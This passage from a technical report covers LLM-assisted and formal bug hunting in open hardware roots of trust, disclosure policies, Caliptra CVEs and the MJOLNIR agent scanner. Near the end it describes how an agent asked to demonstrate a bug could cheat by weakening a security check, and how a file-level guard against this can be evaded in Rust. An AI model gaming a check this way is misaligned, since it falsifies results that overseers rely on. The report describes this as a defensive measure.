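| OTP controller | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| AES | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Public-key accelerator | 7 | 4 | 0 |
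| HMAC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Life cycle controller | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Analog-to-digital converter control | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random-number generator | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared basic circuits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Key manager | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three blocks with no planted bugs | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 39 | 19 | 18 |

Recall was 49%. Nearly half of the missed bugs were in the OTP controller, which stores the chip's root secrets and had weak coverage in OpenTitan's nightly tests. Agents using conventional tools made most of the final identifications, with the linter agent identifying ten of the 19 bugs and the simulator agent four. The agents that looked for unusual lines and known weakness types contributed most often to false reports.

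Collini and colleagues calculate a precision of 51% by excluding the 14 warnings. With the warnings included, 19 of 51 reports were bugs, or 37%. Precision would probably be much lower on the real OpenTitan, because the altered design had unusually many bugs, about one for every 2,100 lines. If the same 12 blocks contained two native bugs, and MARVEL found one of them while producing the same 18 false reports, only one report in 19, or about 5%, would be correct. In the three blocks without planted bugs, MARVEL produced nine warnings and nine false reports, but no confirmed bug.

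### Finding planted bugs by comparison

Collini and colleagues had no official list of the planted bugs, so they made their own by comparing the altered design with the public original. Any contestant can do the same with a diff, a standard program that lists every line that differs between two versions. In a contest design, many of those lines contain the planted bugs.

The organizers expected the written report to prevent this shortcut, since someone who had spotted a changed line would still have to explain the danger and build an exploit. Language models have made both tasks much easier. When Paria and colleagues gave a model bug descriptions and the relevant source files, it wrote tests that triggered the flaws in the serial port and the HMAC block.

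Rostami and colleagues tested the shortcut with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 50 bugs from the 2025 contests. In the simplest setup, the model received only the diff. In the other three, it received the complete altered code and related passages that a search system retrieved from the public repository. One of these three also included the project's development history, and another included the CWE catalog. The models found 83.3% of the bugs with the diff alone and 75.0% to 77.1% with the complete code, so the extra context did not improve detection.

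The researchers then used a language model to rewrite code in the altered designs without changing what the circuits do. The model renamed signals, restructured logic and added harmless differences. The open-source tool Yosys checked mathematically that each rewritten circuit was equivalent to the previous version. Because of these rewrites, a diff also listed many lines unrelated to a bug.

| Setup and measure | Before rewriting | After full rewriting |
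|---|---|---|
| Diff only: bugs found | 83.3% | 54.3% |
| Diff only: reports that were correct | 67.2% | 15.5% |
| Code, repository and CWE catalog: bugs found | 77.1% | 48.9% |
| Code, repository and CWE catalog: reports that were correct | 69.2% | 15.3% |

At about 15% precision, a reviewer has to read more than six reports to find one real bug. Even the lightest rewriting setting, 10%, cut precision by about half. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models mainly compare text and do little real security analysis.

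The results strongly support the claim that the original scores depended on access to the public design. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot reason about hardware, because the models still found about half of the bugs after full rewriting, and a diff full of harmless changes is harder for anyone to interpret. A more direct test would have given the models only the altered code, but every setup included either the diff or the public repository. The researchers also did not measure how well human experts performed on the rewritten code.

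#### How to read the success rates

A detection rate of around 80% on a contest design therefore shows what a model can do when it has a clean copy for comparison. The rate is more relevant to a company that can compare a supplier's modified version of OpenTitan with the public one than to an engineer checking a newly written block, who has no clean copy.

The objection applies less directly to MARVEL. Its agents did not search the public repository, which may help explain why they found 49% of the bugs rather than 80%. But GPT-5's training data may have included OpenTitan's code. Collini and colleagues consider this kind of leak unimportant because the altered design and its bug list are not public. That rules out memorized answers, but the model could still compare the altered design with original code it had memorized. Outsiders also need the organizers' permission to repeat the experiment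 because the contest design is private.

### LASHED's warnings about unaltered designs

Bug hunters searching an unaltered design have no cleaner version to compare it with. In *LASHED*, Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues (2025) searched three such open designs: OpenTitan, the Hummingbird E203 processor and VeeRwolf, a platform for the family of processor cores that Caliptra also uses. They also included a fourth design, from Hack@DAC 2021, which had planted bugs.

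LASHED combines a language model with conventional tools to look for five types of weakness. The model first picks out the signals that need protection. A linter or formal tool then checks them, for example by trying to prove that a register cannot change once its lock is set. Finally, the model discards results it classifies as harmless and explains the rest.

The researchers tried two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, with four sets of instructions each. Across all four designs, these eight combinations flagged 545 possible weaknesses, of which the researchers judged 277 plausible, a precision of 51%. The 277 may include duplicates, because different combinations can flag the same code. Precision was 50% on OpenTitan but only 10% on VeeRwolf, largely because the model kept mistaking ordinary control registers for locks.

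The paper emphasizes a higher precision, 87.5%, from the best of the eight combinations. In that combination, the instructions gave GPT-4o an example of each weakness and asked it to reconsider its answers. It flagged 40 items, and the researchers judged 35 of them plausible. With the same instructions, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 47%.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the results by reading the code, which they acknowledge could lead to mistakes. They do not mention reporting any results to OpenTitan or receiving a maintainer's opinion, so their plausible findings in OpenTitan are unconfirmed warnings. The precision figure measures how often the researchers agreed with their own tool. Even experts on a design can judge the same report differently, as the Caliptra maintainers' disagreement over 56 findings showed.

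### A native bug found by property checking

Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the security company Cycuity found a weakness in OpenTitan's own code, and the project fixed it. They worked with Dominic Rizzo of OpenTitan to examine the OTP controller, which contains a fixed random key that scrambles other secrets before the chip stores them. According to *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023), those secrets include the device's root secret and the tokens that unlock it.

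The team began with one security rule, that nobody should be able to read this key at the controller's outputs. They tested it with Cycuity's Radix, an information-flow tracking tool. During a simulation, such a tool marks the secret and every signal whose value depends on it. If a mark reaches a forbidden output, the engineers trace it back to find the cause. The method can reveal a leak even if the key has changed form on the way, whereas a search for the key's exact value would miss it.

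The unscrambled key never reached the controller's outputs. But Rizzo and Oberg explain in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that the scrambling circuit inside the controller was releasing intermediate values. Like AES, this kind of cipher works in rounds, and someone who sees the data after only a few rounds may be able to work back to the key.

MITRE's *CWE-1431* illustrates the mistake with a simplified ten-round circuit. The register that holds the working data is connected directly to the output, so every intermediate value appears there. A separate signal, `valid`, turns on when the result is final. The fix changes one line:

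```
before:  assign data_o = data_state_q;
after:   assign data_o = (valid) ? data_state_q : 0;
```

The output is now zero until the last round is complete. An ordinary functional test would probably pass with either line, because it waits for `valid` and then checks the final result. The flaw shows up only if someone has written a rule about what the output must not reveal.

The danger was small because the controller kept the intermediate values from leaving the block. Rizzo and Oberg rate the risk as low and call the fix a precaution. The researchers reported the weakness with a proposed solution, and OpenTitan issued a patch, according to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025). MITRE links to the proposed code change, which Andres Meza submitted in June 2022.

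The team considered this a common mistake in cryptographic hardware, but the CWE catalog had no entry for it. MITRE added one in April 2025, according to UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face*, so designers outside OpenTitan can now check their own chips for the same problem.

The method has two main limits. Someone has to write the right rule for each secret, which takes detailed knowledge of the design. A simulation can also miss a leak if the tests never put the circuit into the state where it occurs.

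### Which findings reached the projects

Few academic findings have a public trail from a report to a confirmed fix in OpenTitan. The clearest cases, including three from the earlier work on physical attacks, are these:

| Finding in OpenTitan | Who was involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values at the scrambler's output | UC San Diego, Cycuity and OpenTitan | OpenTitan fixed it after the 2022 report |
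| Weak protection of the AES block against faults | Google, lowRISC and Graz University of Technology | The researchers added protections before the production tape-out |
| Possible weakness in the generator of AES masks | Outside researchers helping lowRISC | lowRISC replaced the generator before the production tape-out |
| Flaw in the paired processor cores | Researchers using a method published in 2024 | The developers fixed it before tape-out |

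OpenTitan's developers took part in at least the first three of these projects. Their involvement probably made it easier to tell a real weakness from a harmless oddity and to get a fix accepted. It also makes these cases poor evidence of what academics find when they search the public code on their own.

The list may be incomplete, since a researcher can submit a correction without writing a paper about it. Other work is hard to classify. Moroze's *Kronos* describes a formal proof about resetting hardware based on OpenTitan. His team had to change that hardware for security reasons, but a change to a derived design does not by itself show that OpenTitan had a bug.

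The contests add nothing to the list, because a planted bug needs no fix in the real design. Their direct benefit to OpenTitan is smaller than one would expect from the number of participants, although they train people who may later find native bugs.

Caliptra has received much less of this attention. None of these contests or studies searched its assembled hardware. LASHED scanned VeeRwolf, but that is only a platform for processor cores related to Caliptra's. The main exception is MacDonald and colleagues' AI-agent search, whose findings went to Caliptra's maintainers for judgment.

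## How reported flaws are handled and what the advisories record

Most root-of-trust projects ask people to report flaws privately, because attackers would learn about a flaw posted online as soon as the developers did. The developers keep the flaw secret during an embargo while they prepare a fix, then publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, its severity and the affected versions. An advisory usually has a CVE number, which helps companies match it to the products they run. OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenPRoT broadly follow this process, but they differ in how long an embargo can last and who learns about a flaw before the public does.

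### Reporting a flaw to OpenTitan

OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* covers the project's hardware design, firmware, documentation and infrastructure. A report by email goes through these steps:

1. The finder writes to the security team without describing the flaw, because this first message is unencrypted.
2. A team member replies within three working days with an encryption key. The finder can check the key against a fingerprint in OpenTitan's public repository.
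3. The finder sends a description of the flaw and its impact, steps to reproduce it or a working example, and any evidence that attackers are already using it.
4. The team acknowledges the report within three working days, checks whether the flaw is real and keeps the finder informed.
5. The developers prepare a fix or a mitigation, which reduces the danger without removing the flaw.
6. OpenTitan publishes the details and credits the finder, who can choose to remain anonymous.

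A finder can also use GitHub's private reporting form and then alert the team by email.

OpenTitan sets no deadline for fixing a flaw or publishing it. It asks finders to stay silent until a fix or mitigation is in place and users have had a reasonable time to apply it. For a flaw in mutable firmware, this might take weeks. Fully fixing a flaw in the boot ROM or RTL requires a new chip, so a finder who followed the request literally could wait years if no mitigation existed. Some other projects set a date in advance. Trusted Firmware, which develops open-source firmware for Arm processors, publishes by default 90 days after it receives a report, according to its *Security Incident Handling Process*.

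#### Deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has added fixed deadlines for the most urgent cases. The law applies to lowRISC as OpenTitan's "open-source software steward", meaning an organization that supports an open-source project over the long term without being the product's manufacturer. If attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in OpenTitan, lowRISC has to send three reports:

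| Deadline | Content |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after lowRISC becomes aware of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after lowRISC becomes aware of it | A first assessment of the severity and impact, with any available mitigations |
| 14 days after a fix is available | A final report on the cause, the impact and the remedy |

Suppose lowRISC becomes aware of an attack at noon on a Monday. The early warning is due by noon on Tuesday and the assessment by noon on Thursday. If a fix is ready 30 days after that Monday, the final report is due within the next 14 days. None of these deadlines applies to the fix itself.

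The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the public may not learn anything from them. The reporting deadlines start to run only when lowRISC is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. A weakness that a researcher finds but nobody has used in an attack, such as the one in OpenTitan's scrambling circuit, would not trigger these three reports.

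### Who hears about a flaw early

Some companies can learn about an OpenTitan flaw before a fix exists. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) lists advance notice of security issues as a benefit of Gold membership, the highest paid tier, but not of Silver or Bronze. The same announcement also lists "CVE disclosure" as an advantage of membership in general, so lower tiers may receive some notice too.

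This arrangement leaves out companies that may need the warning. lowRISC designed the Silver tier for chip vendors that build OpenTitan blocks into their own products, but it does not promise them notice before a fix. Companies outside the membership can use the design for free but have no claim to early notice either. The delay can be expensive for a chip vendor, because if it sends a design to the factory during the embargo, every chip will contain the flaw, whereas a software vendor can usually still send out an update.

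Keeping the group small makes leaks less likely, and Gold members contribute many of the engineers who might write the fix. But a company's membership fee is a poor measure of how badly a flaw would affect its customers. Trusted Firmware instead lets organizations register by explaining why they need to know, for example because they have deployed products that may need a patch. Its security teams vet each request. Trusted Firmware first notifies a smaller group, mainly operators of large shared systems that give customers direct access to the hardware.

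#### OpenPRoT's unfinished list

OpenPRoT has drafted a more detailed procedure than OpenTitan's. Under the draft, OpenPRoT's security team would acknowledge a report within two working days and assign each accepted report to a developer within seven calendar days. Publication would follow within 90 days, with about 30 days for the developers to fix the flaw and 60 days for product makers to distribute the fix. Each project member would have a contact on a private alert list.

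Other companies could apply to join, but product makers would need a trademark license and a publicly listed product. A company still preparing its first product would not qualify, even though it could fix the flaw before any customer was at risk.

OpenPRoT's draft security policy lists both the mailing list's address and the sign-up page as "tbd", and it does not define the trademark process. wmaroneAMD (2026) proposed the text in March 2026, in *Create a security policy*, as an adaptation of Caliptra's policy. In the discussion, another maintainer was unsure how the project could warn affected companies during an embargo without an outgoing list. Until the project sets one up, the 60 days set aside for product makers will help only those that OpenPRoT contacts in some other way.

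#### Caliptra's own CVE numbers

Caliptra's procedure is probably similar to OpenPRoT's draft, which is based on it. Caliptra has had a written policy since at least October 2023, when Ferraro (2023) added one to a Caliptra repository in *Create Security and Response policy*.

Unlike OpenPRoT, Caliptra can issue its own CVE numbers because the CVE Program has made it a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), a body that can assign these numbers within an agreed scope. This lets people who know the code write the public description. The drawback is that the project also has a large say in which of its own flaws get a number. The maintainer who raised the mailing-list problem for OpenPRoT had worked on Caliptra, and he thought running a CNA would be too much overhead for the newer project.

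### The public record

Caliptra published five CVEs for its core firmware between June and August 2026. Their severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| CVE | Published | Severity | Component | Flaw | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | 23 June | High (7.2) | Runtime | A companion microcontroller can receive unverified firmware | Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team |
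| CVE-2026-6458 | 23 June | Medium (5.1) | Runtime | An integrity check can miss the first part of an encrypted message | Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team |
| CVE-2026-7328 | 22 July | Medium (6.8) | Runtime | Commands accept unchecked addresses | An early version of MJOLNIR |
| CVE-2026-11835 | 4 August | Medium (5.6) | Boot ROM | Firmware can change after the ROM checks it | None credited |
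| CVE-2026-11836 | 4 August | Low (1.8) | Boot ROM and mutable firmware | A debug permission can work on the wrong device | None credited |

MacDonald and colleagues matched these five CVEs to code changes made after the March 2026 firmware release. The table may not list every Caliptra advisory, because it leaves out any about older releases, the hardware or the companion microcontroller's software.

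People close to the project found all the flaws whose finders are known. Nvidia is one of Caliptra's founders, and four of the MJOLNIR paper's five authors did their work at Google, another founder. Caliptra's advisories credit nobody for finding CVE-2026-11835 (Caliptra, 2026) or CVE-2026-11836 (Caliptra, *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding*, 2026).

OpenTitan and OpenPRoT may have published no advisories on GitHub, but neither count is confirmed. OpenPRoT's disclosure policy was still a draft in March. A count of zero would not show that either project had no flaws. OpenTitan's developers fixed several weaknesses before the production tape-out, when no production chips were in use and there was little need for an advisory. In 2026, maintainers confirmed new security-relevant bugs that MJOLNIR had found, eight in OpenTitan and ten in OpenPRoT. The researchers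 are withholding identifying details until fixes are ready.

### CVE-2026-5818: an update that skipped verification

Version 2 of Caliptra has an optional microcontroller, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which receives firmware updates for the surrounding chip. The MCU's own firmware can be updated without interrupting the machine's work, which is called a "hitless" update. Caliptra is supposed to verify the new firmware before it runs.

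Caliptra (2026) attributes CVE-2026-5818 to an incorrect check of a value returned by a function. The mistake was in the code that activates new firmware, and it let an attacker bypass Caliptra's verification. The invented example below shows how a mistake of this type can happen:

```
1   let result = check_image(image);
2   if result.is_err() {
3       return FAILURE;
4   }
5   activate(image);
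```

Suppose `check_image` returns an error only when it cannot complete the check, and otherwise returns "authorized" or "rejected". Line 2 stops an image that the function could not check, but it lets a rejected image through because the function returned no error. The code should accept an image only if the result is "authorized".

Rust offers limited protection against this kind of mistake. Its compiler can require the programmer to handle an error, but it cannot determine which results should permit an update. Tests with a genuine image or one too damaged to examine would both pass. Catching the mistake requires a test with a readable image that the manufacturer has not authorized.

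The CVSS score reflects that an attacker needs high privileges and specific conditions, but can then affect other parts of the chip as well as Caliptra, because the MCU handles updates for those parts. The flaw was in runtime versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0, and Caliptra fixed it in 2.0.2 and 2.1.1.

CVSS scores each flaw separately, so the scores may not reflect what an attacker could do by combining two. To exploit CVE-2026-11835, the ROM flaw, an attacker must already control the MCU's firmware. CVE-2026-5818 might have provided that control, and version 2.1.0 had both flaws, so an attacker could in principle have used it to exploit the ROM flaw.

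### CVE-2026-7328: commands with unchecked addresses

Caliptra gives each program that uses its mailbox a privilege level and reserves some commands for the more trusted level, PL0. According to Caliptra's *Unverified AXI Address in Subsystem Mode Commands Enables Denial of Service* (2026), three commands in runtime firmware 2.1.0 lacked authorization and accepted unverified addresses on AXI, the bus that connects Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

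An attack could work as follows:

1. A program without PL0 privileges sends a command containing an address of its choice.
2. Caliptra accepts the command without properly checking the caller or the address.
3. Caliptra's direct memory access (DMA) hardware, which moves data without using the processor for each step, contacts that address with Caliptra's own access rights.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because a trusted component uses its authority on behalf of a caller that lacks it. The simplest result is a denial of service, in which Caliptra stops responding. MacDonald and colleagues also list arbitrary DMA, where the caller can direct Caliptra's memory accesses, as a possible result.

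The damage depends on the integrator's chip. If the bus lets Caliptra reach only a small buffer for incoming firmware, the attacker may be able to do little more than stop the service. If Caliptra can also reach memory that belongs to another program, the attacker might be able to read or change that program's data. The Caliptra project warns that effects beyond availability depend on the integration, but the published score of 6.8 is based on no loss of confidentiality and only a small effect on the integrity of other components. Each integrator therefore has to reassess the flaw for its own chip.

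The record is also inconsistent about who can carry out the attack. Caliptra describes a "privileged local attacker" but scores the flaw as requiring only low privileges. The score better fits MacDonald and colleagues' account, in which unprivileged callers could issue commands reserved for privileged ones.

### Fixes without an advisory

MacDonald and colleagues counted 34 Caliptra fixes, including 22 for security bugs without a CVE. A company that follows only CVEs would learn of five of the 27 security bugs, or 19%, a total that excludes hardening changes.

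The full list shows what kinds of mistake developers have been making in Caliptra:

| Type of weakness | Number | Example fixed without a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 5 | Callers without PL0 privileges could submit the list of firmware that Caliptra authorizes |
| Faulty authentication | 4 | Debug unlock could succeed when the fuses for the permitted key's hash were blank or erased |
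| Faulty signature or integrity check | 3 | A post-quantum signature check ignored a padding byte |
| Change between a check and its use | 3 | Caliptra hashed a debug-unlock key while the key was still in shared memory |
| Secrets left in memory | 4 | Decrypted keys remained in temporary memory after use |
| Other | 15 | Caliptra recorded a caller's unchecked measurement when it should have used a hash it had verified |

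The first four rows contain 15 of the 34 bugs. A reviewer has to know which callers and inputs Caliptra should trust to find most of them, because the program does not crash when it accepts the wrong ones. Only one of the 34 is classed as an out-of-bounds read, and none as an out-of-bounds write. This fits NCC Group's earlier finding that memory errors were rare in Caliptra's Rust code.

The figure of 15 depends on how the researchers classified the bugs. They put CVE-2026-5818 under faulty authentication, while Caliptra labels it an incorrect check of a return value. Caliptra's labels for CVE-2026-6458 and CVE-2026-11836 also fall outside the four groups. Using Caliptra's labels for these three bugs would reduce the total to 12.

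#### Good and bad reasons for silence

MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that some fixes do not need an advisory. A bug may be in an unfinished feature that no product uses, or another safeguard may stop an attacker from reaching it. A missing layer of defense may help only an attacker who can also glitch the chip. If the project published an advisory for each of these, integrators would spend time on notices that did not affect them and might overlook a serious one.

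Other reasons would be harder to defend, such as wanting to avoid the work or embarrassment of a CVE, or fixing a mistake as an ordinary bug without noticing that an attacker could use it. There is no evidence that Caliptra's maintainers hid flaws to protect its reputation. But the public list of changes does not include the reasons why most of these bugs have no CVE, so an outsider cannot tell whether the maintainers decided against one or overlooked the need for it.

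CVE-2026-7328 was partly a failure to reserve commands for PL0 callers. Developers fixed the same kind of omission four more times without a CVE. The affected commands included ones that activate firmware, derive a stable key and update a register used to record measurements. CVE-2026-7328 also involved unchecked addresses, which may have made it more serious than the others. That would justify treating it differently, but an integrator would still want to know that less trusted software could send these commands in the March release.

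Failing to publish an advisory does more harm when the flaw is in the boot ROM. The ROM bug described earlier, in which the next stage's starting address could be outside the verified image, has no CVE. A company that has already made chips with the old ROM needs to know about the bug so that it can judge the risk and perhaps add a restriction elsewhere. This is true even if an attacker would need a validly signed image to exploit the bug, which would be a reasonable argument against an advisory.

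The 22 bugs therefore can't be counted as 22 missing advisories. The researchers selected them from the development history, and one of the researchers is affiliated with Caliptra, so the classification is informed but not fully independent. Integrators could check these judgments if each security fix came with a short public note explaining why it did or did not receive a CVE.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

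An open project usually has to publish its fix as source code, and the change can reveal the flaw. If a developer adds a line that refuses a command unless the caller has PL0 privileges, anyone who reads the change can infer that the previous release accepted the command from other callers, and that devices without the update still do. Attackers can also compare two versions of closed firmware, but they first have to obtain the compiled files and work out what the machine code does. In an open repository, they may see the source change before the vendor has built an update.

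To reduce this risk, OpenPRoT's draft would have developers prepare a fix in a private copy of the repository. When they moved the fix to the public repository, they would describe the change without mentioning the CVE number, the possible impact or how the flaw was found. The advisory would appear only when the embargo ended.

A neutral description does not hide the code, however, and attackers can use language models to examine each new change, as Rostami and colleagues did to find planted bugs in a list of changed lines. Those bugs were easier to spot than many real ones, but an attacker needs only a few successes. A vague description can also mislead defenders, since a company that copies only important fixes into its own version of the firmware might skip one that looks like routine maintenance.

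Trusted Firmware normally releases a fix as soon as possible and the details of the flaw later. If a skilled attacker could reconstruct the exploit from the fix, it can instead withhold the fix from the public until the disclosure date and share it privately with registered organizations. OpenTitan's policy does not specify whether the fix or the advisory is released first.

#### How long the gap lasted in Caliptra

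The gap between a public fix and its advisory is the time from when developers merge the fix into the public code to when the advisory appears. MacDonald and colleagues do not give exact merge dates for the five Caliptra CVEs, but they report that developers merged all the fixes in April 2026 or later, so each gap can be no longer than the time from 1 April 2026 to the advisory. The CVE records also give the date Caliptra reserved each number, which shows that it was already handling the flaw by then.

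| CVE | Number reserved | Record published | Days between | Longest possible gap after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | 8 April | 23 June | 76 | 83 days |
| CVE-2026-6458 | 16 April | 23 June | 68 | 83 days |
| CVE-2026-7328 | 28 April | 22 July | 85 | 112 days |
| CVE-2026-11835 | 9 June | 4 August | 56 | 125 days |
| CVE-2026-11836 | 9 June | 4 August | 56 | 125 days |

The version numbers help narrow the range. By 24 June, Caliptra's record for CVE-2026-5818 listed runtime version 2.1.1 as unaffected, so that version was probably already public. CVE-2026-7328 affects only version 2.1.0, so 2.1.1 should contain its fix too. If so, anyone could see the fix at least 28 days before the advisory. By the same reasoning, the firmware part of the fix for CVE-2026-11836 was public at least 41 days before its advisory. These estimates would be too high if Caliptra named version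 2.1.1 in the record before releasing it.

For CVE-2026-5818 and CVE-2026-6458, the gap between the fix becoming public and the advisory could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 83 days. The records alone do not give a minimum gap for CVE-2026-11835 either. However, GitHub numbers code changes in the order developers propose them, and the public change that fixed CVE-2026-11835 has a lower number than the one for CVE-2026-7328. The fix for CVE-2026-11835 was therefore probably also visible by late June, about six weeks before the advisory.

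A gap of four to six weeks would fit within the 60 days that OpenPRoT's draft allows for product makers to distribute a fix. That time helps only if those companies know the fix is urgent, and it is not publicly known whether Caliptra warned its integrators privately. Without a warning, an attacker who studied the code changes could know more about the danger than a company waiting for an advisory. The 22 bugs without a CVE still have no advisory, so integrators who want those fixes have to follow every firmware release, not just the ones that mention a CVE.

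## AI agents that search the public code

MJOLNIR is a system of AI agents that searches the source code of roots of trust for security flaws. MacDonald and colleagues tested it on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings, including some repeats, as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. By comparison, NCC Group's reviewers reported 26 findings in Caliptra in 2023. In a separate test, MJOLNIR missed at least half of the bugs.

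### Why crashes are a poor guide

Automated bug-finding tools need a sign that something has gone wrong, usually a crash. Engineers often build the program under test with sanitizers, extra checks that report an error when the program misuses memory. The AI systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, confirmed bugs through crashes and sanitizer reports.

Many root-of-trust bugs, like the missing caller check in the invented signing function, never cause a crash. To recognize such a bug, an agent has to know which callers the project trusts. A crash may do little lasting harm because a watchdog timer resets the chip, so MJOLNIR's agents report a crash only if it could give an attacker lasting control of the program or corrupt data that survives the reset.

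OpenTitan's firmware checks some values twice to defend against fault injection. An agent that doesn't know the reason may report the second check as redundant code, and may also overlook a place where a programmer forgot to add one.

Agents also need a way to run the code. Most tools of this kind supply inputs through files, command lines or web requests, but Caliptra's firmware takes mailbox commands from the surrounding chip. Without a chip, an agent has to use the project's simulated hardware.

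### How a scan works

Each project needs a short threat model, which took between 59 and 84 lines in the study. All the agents in an ordinary scan receive it. The scan then has six steps:

1. **Project summary.** One agent surveys the code and documentation. It describes the boot stages, the trust boundaries and any deliberate countermeasures that look like mistakes. Other agents can ask it questions later.
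2. **File audit.** A separate agent reads each source file and proposes possible bugs. It can look up related code elsewhere in the project.
3. **Deduplication.** An agent merges findings that have the same cause, such as several calls to one unprotected function.
4. **Skeptical review.** An agent tries to reject each finding. It must assume that any code it cannot locate is safe, and it can rate a bug as exploitable only after building a step-by-step argument from the source.
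5. **Test.** An agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw and runs it with the project's own tools. For RTL, it uses the open-source simulator Verilator.
6. **Final review.** The reviewing agent reads the test and its output, and decides whether they demonstrate a flaw in the real code.

For the signing function, the summary would include the rule that only privileged software may request a signature. The file audit would show that the function never checks its caller, and the reviewer would look for a check elsewhere. The test would send an unprivileged request to find out whether the function returns a signature.

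An agent told to demonstrate a bug might cheat by weakening a security check and then showing that the check fails. MJOLNIR therefore marks a demonstration as unverified unless the agent ran a test command and changed only test files. The rule applies to whole files, but Rust programmers often put tests in the same file as production code, so an agent could change production code there without being flagged. The final review may catch such changes, but MacDonald and colleagues did not check every test by hand, and they treat a working test as evidence rather than proof.

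When a test fails, the agents close the finding only if the attempt reveals a safeguard that prevents the attack. If a programmer has forgotten a countermeasure against voltage glitches, for example, the finding stays open as unverified because no simulated test can confirm the danger.

### Results on Caliptra's runtime firmware

The researchers studied Caliptra's runtime firmware most closely. They ran MJOLNIR three times with each of three commercial models: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. For comparison, they also ran Flash as a single agent with a general security-audit prompt and no later review or testing. Caliptra maintainers then judged the findings without knowing which setup or model had produced them. They judged every finding from most setups and a random sample from the three with the most findings.

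| Setup | Findings per run | Judged real | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJOLNIR, Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | 100% | $180.03 |
| MJOLNIR, Flash, no threat model | 7 | 16 of 21 | 76.2% | $162.02 |
| MJOLNIR, Flash, no project summary agent | 8.3 | 20 of 25 | 80% | $214.57 |
| Single agent, Flash, whole directory | 4.7 | 11 of 14 | 78.6% | $3.50 |
| Single agent, Flash, file by file | 33 | 9 of 12 | 75% | $4.60 |
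| MJOLNIR, Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 | 83.3% | $31.16 |
| MJOLNIR, Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | $7.62 |

The two single-agent rows show results for agents that had the threat model. Without it, the whole-directory agent's precision fell to 66.7%, while the other agent's stayed at 75%.

Knowledge of the project seems to reduce false alarms. When the researchers removed the threat model or the summary agent, MJOLNIR began reporting documented design decisions as authentication flaws.

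The samples are small, however. Sonnet's three correct findings mean very little, because a tool that is right only half the time would get three out of three one time in eight. Flash's 24 are stronger evidence, because a tool with 88% precision would get 24 independent findings right only about one time in 20. But some of the 24 are repeat findings of the same bug from different runs, so they are not independent.

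The simple agent is also better than it looks from its precision alone. Working file by file, it produced 33 findings per run. If three quarters were real, it produced about 25 real findings for $4.60, while MJOLNIR with the same model produced eight for $180. However, the simple agent does not merge duplicates, so one mistake may appear several times in its list, and none of its findings comes with a test. A maintainer would have to merge the duplicates and write the tests by hand.

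### Results on the other code

The researchers scanned five other targets once each, using Flash.

| Target | Lines of code | Findings | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's MCU boot ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 10 | 9 | $113.89 |
| Caliptra's DPE | 14,300 | 0 | – | $39.36 |
| OpenTitan's ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 3 | 3 | $47.34 |
| OpenTitan's Earl Grey RTL, top level | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | $146.16 |
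| OpenPRoT's platform services | 7,800 | 11 | 10 | $60.46 |

Maintainers confirmed 27 of the 29 findings, which cost about $15 each. EE Times asked in *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery* whether AI models would find many flaws in hardware, as they already did in software. The five RTL findings are the most relevant to that question. They were native bugs, each with a working simulation test, and maintainers accepted all five. Earlier AI searches of OpenTitan's RTL had turned up mainly planted bugs and unconfirmed warnings.

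The empty result for the DPE is harder to interpret. The agents proposed seven possible bugs there, and the skeptical review rejected them all. NCC Group had concentrated on the DPE in 2023, so the DPE's worst flaws may already have been fixed. But the review sometimes rejects real bugs, and nobody asked the maintainers to judge these seven.

### Known bugs it missed

To measure recall, the researchers scanned Caliptra's March 2026 firmware for the 34 bugs that developers later fixed. The fixes came after both Gemini models' published training cutoffs, so the models probably had not seen them. The table compares one MJOLNIR run with the best of four single-agent setups on each model.

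| Known bugs | Number | MJOLNIR, Flash | Single agent, Flash | MJOLNIR, Argon | Single agent, Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a CVE | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without a CVE | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Hardening | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Most of the difference between the two models comes from the review rather than the search. In the file audit, Flash flagged 18 of the 34 bugs and Argon flagged 19. Flash's reviewing agent then wrongly dismissed eight, including CVE-2026-11835, the flaw that let firmware change after Caliptra's boot ROM had checked it. Argon's dismissed only two, both failures to erase secrets from memory. Flash's review was strict enough to give it perfect precision on the runtime firmware, but that strictness probably also led it to reject real bugs.

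MJOLNIR missed ten of the bugs fixed without a CVE with both models. Finding most of them would have required comparing the code with an outside standard or knowing which hardware settings survive a reset. Each audit starts from a single file, so the agent has to work out for itself that code in other files matters.

MJOLNIR found three more bugs than the simple agent with Flash and five more with Argon. Each figure comes from a single run, and MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that small differences may be due to chance.

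### Repeat scans find different bugs

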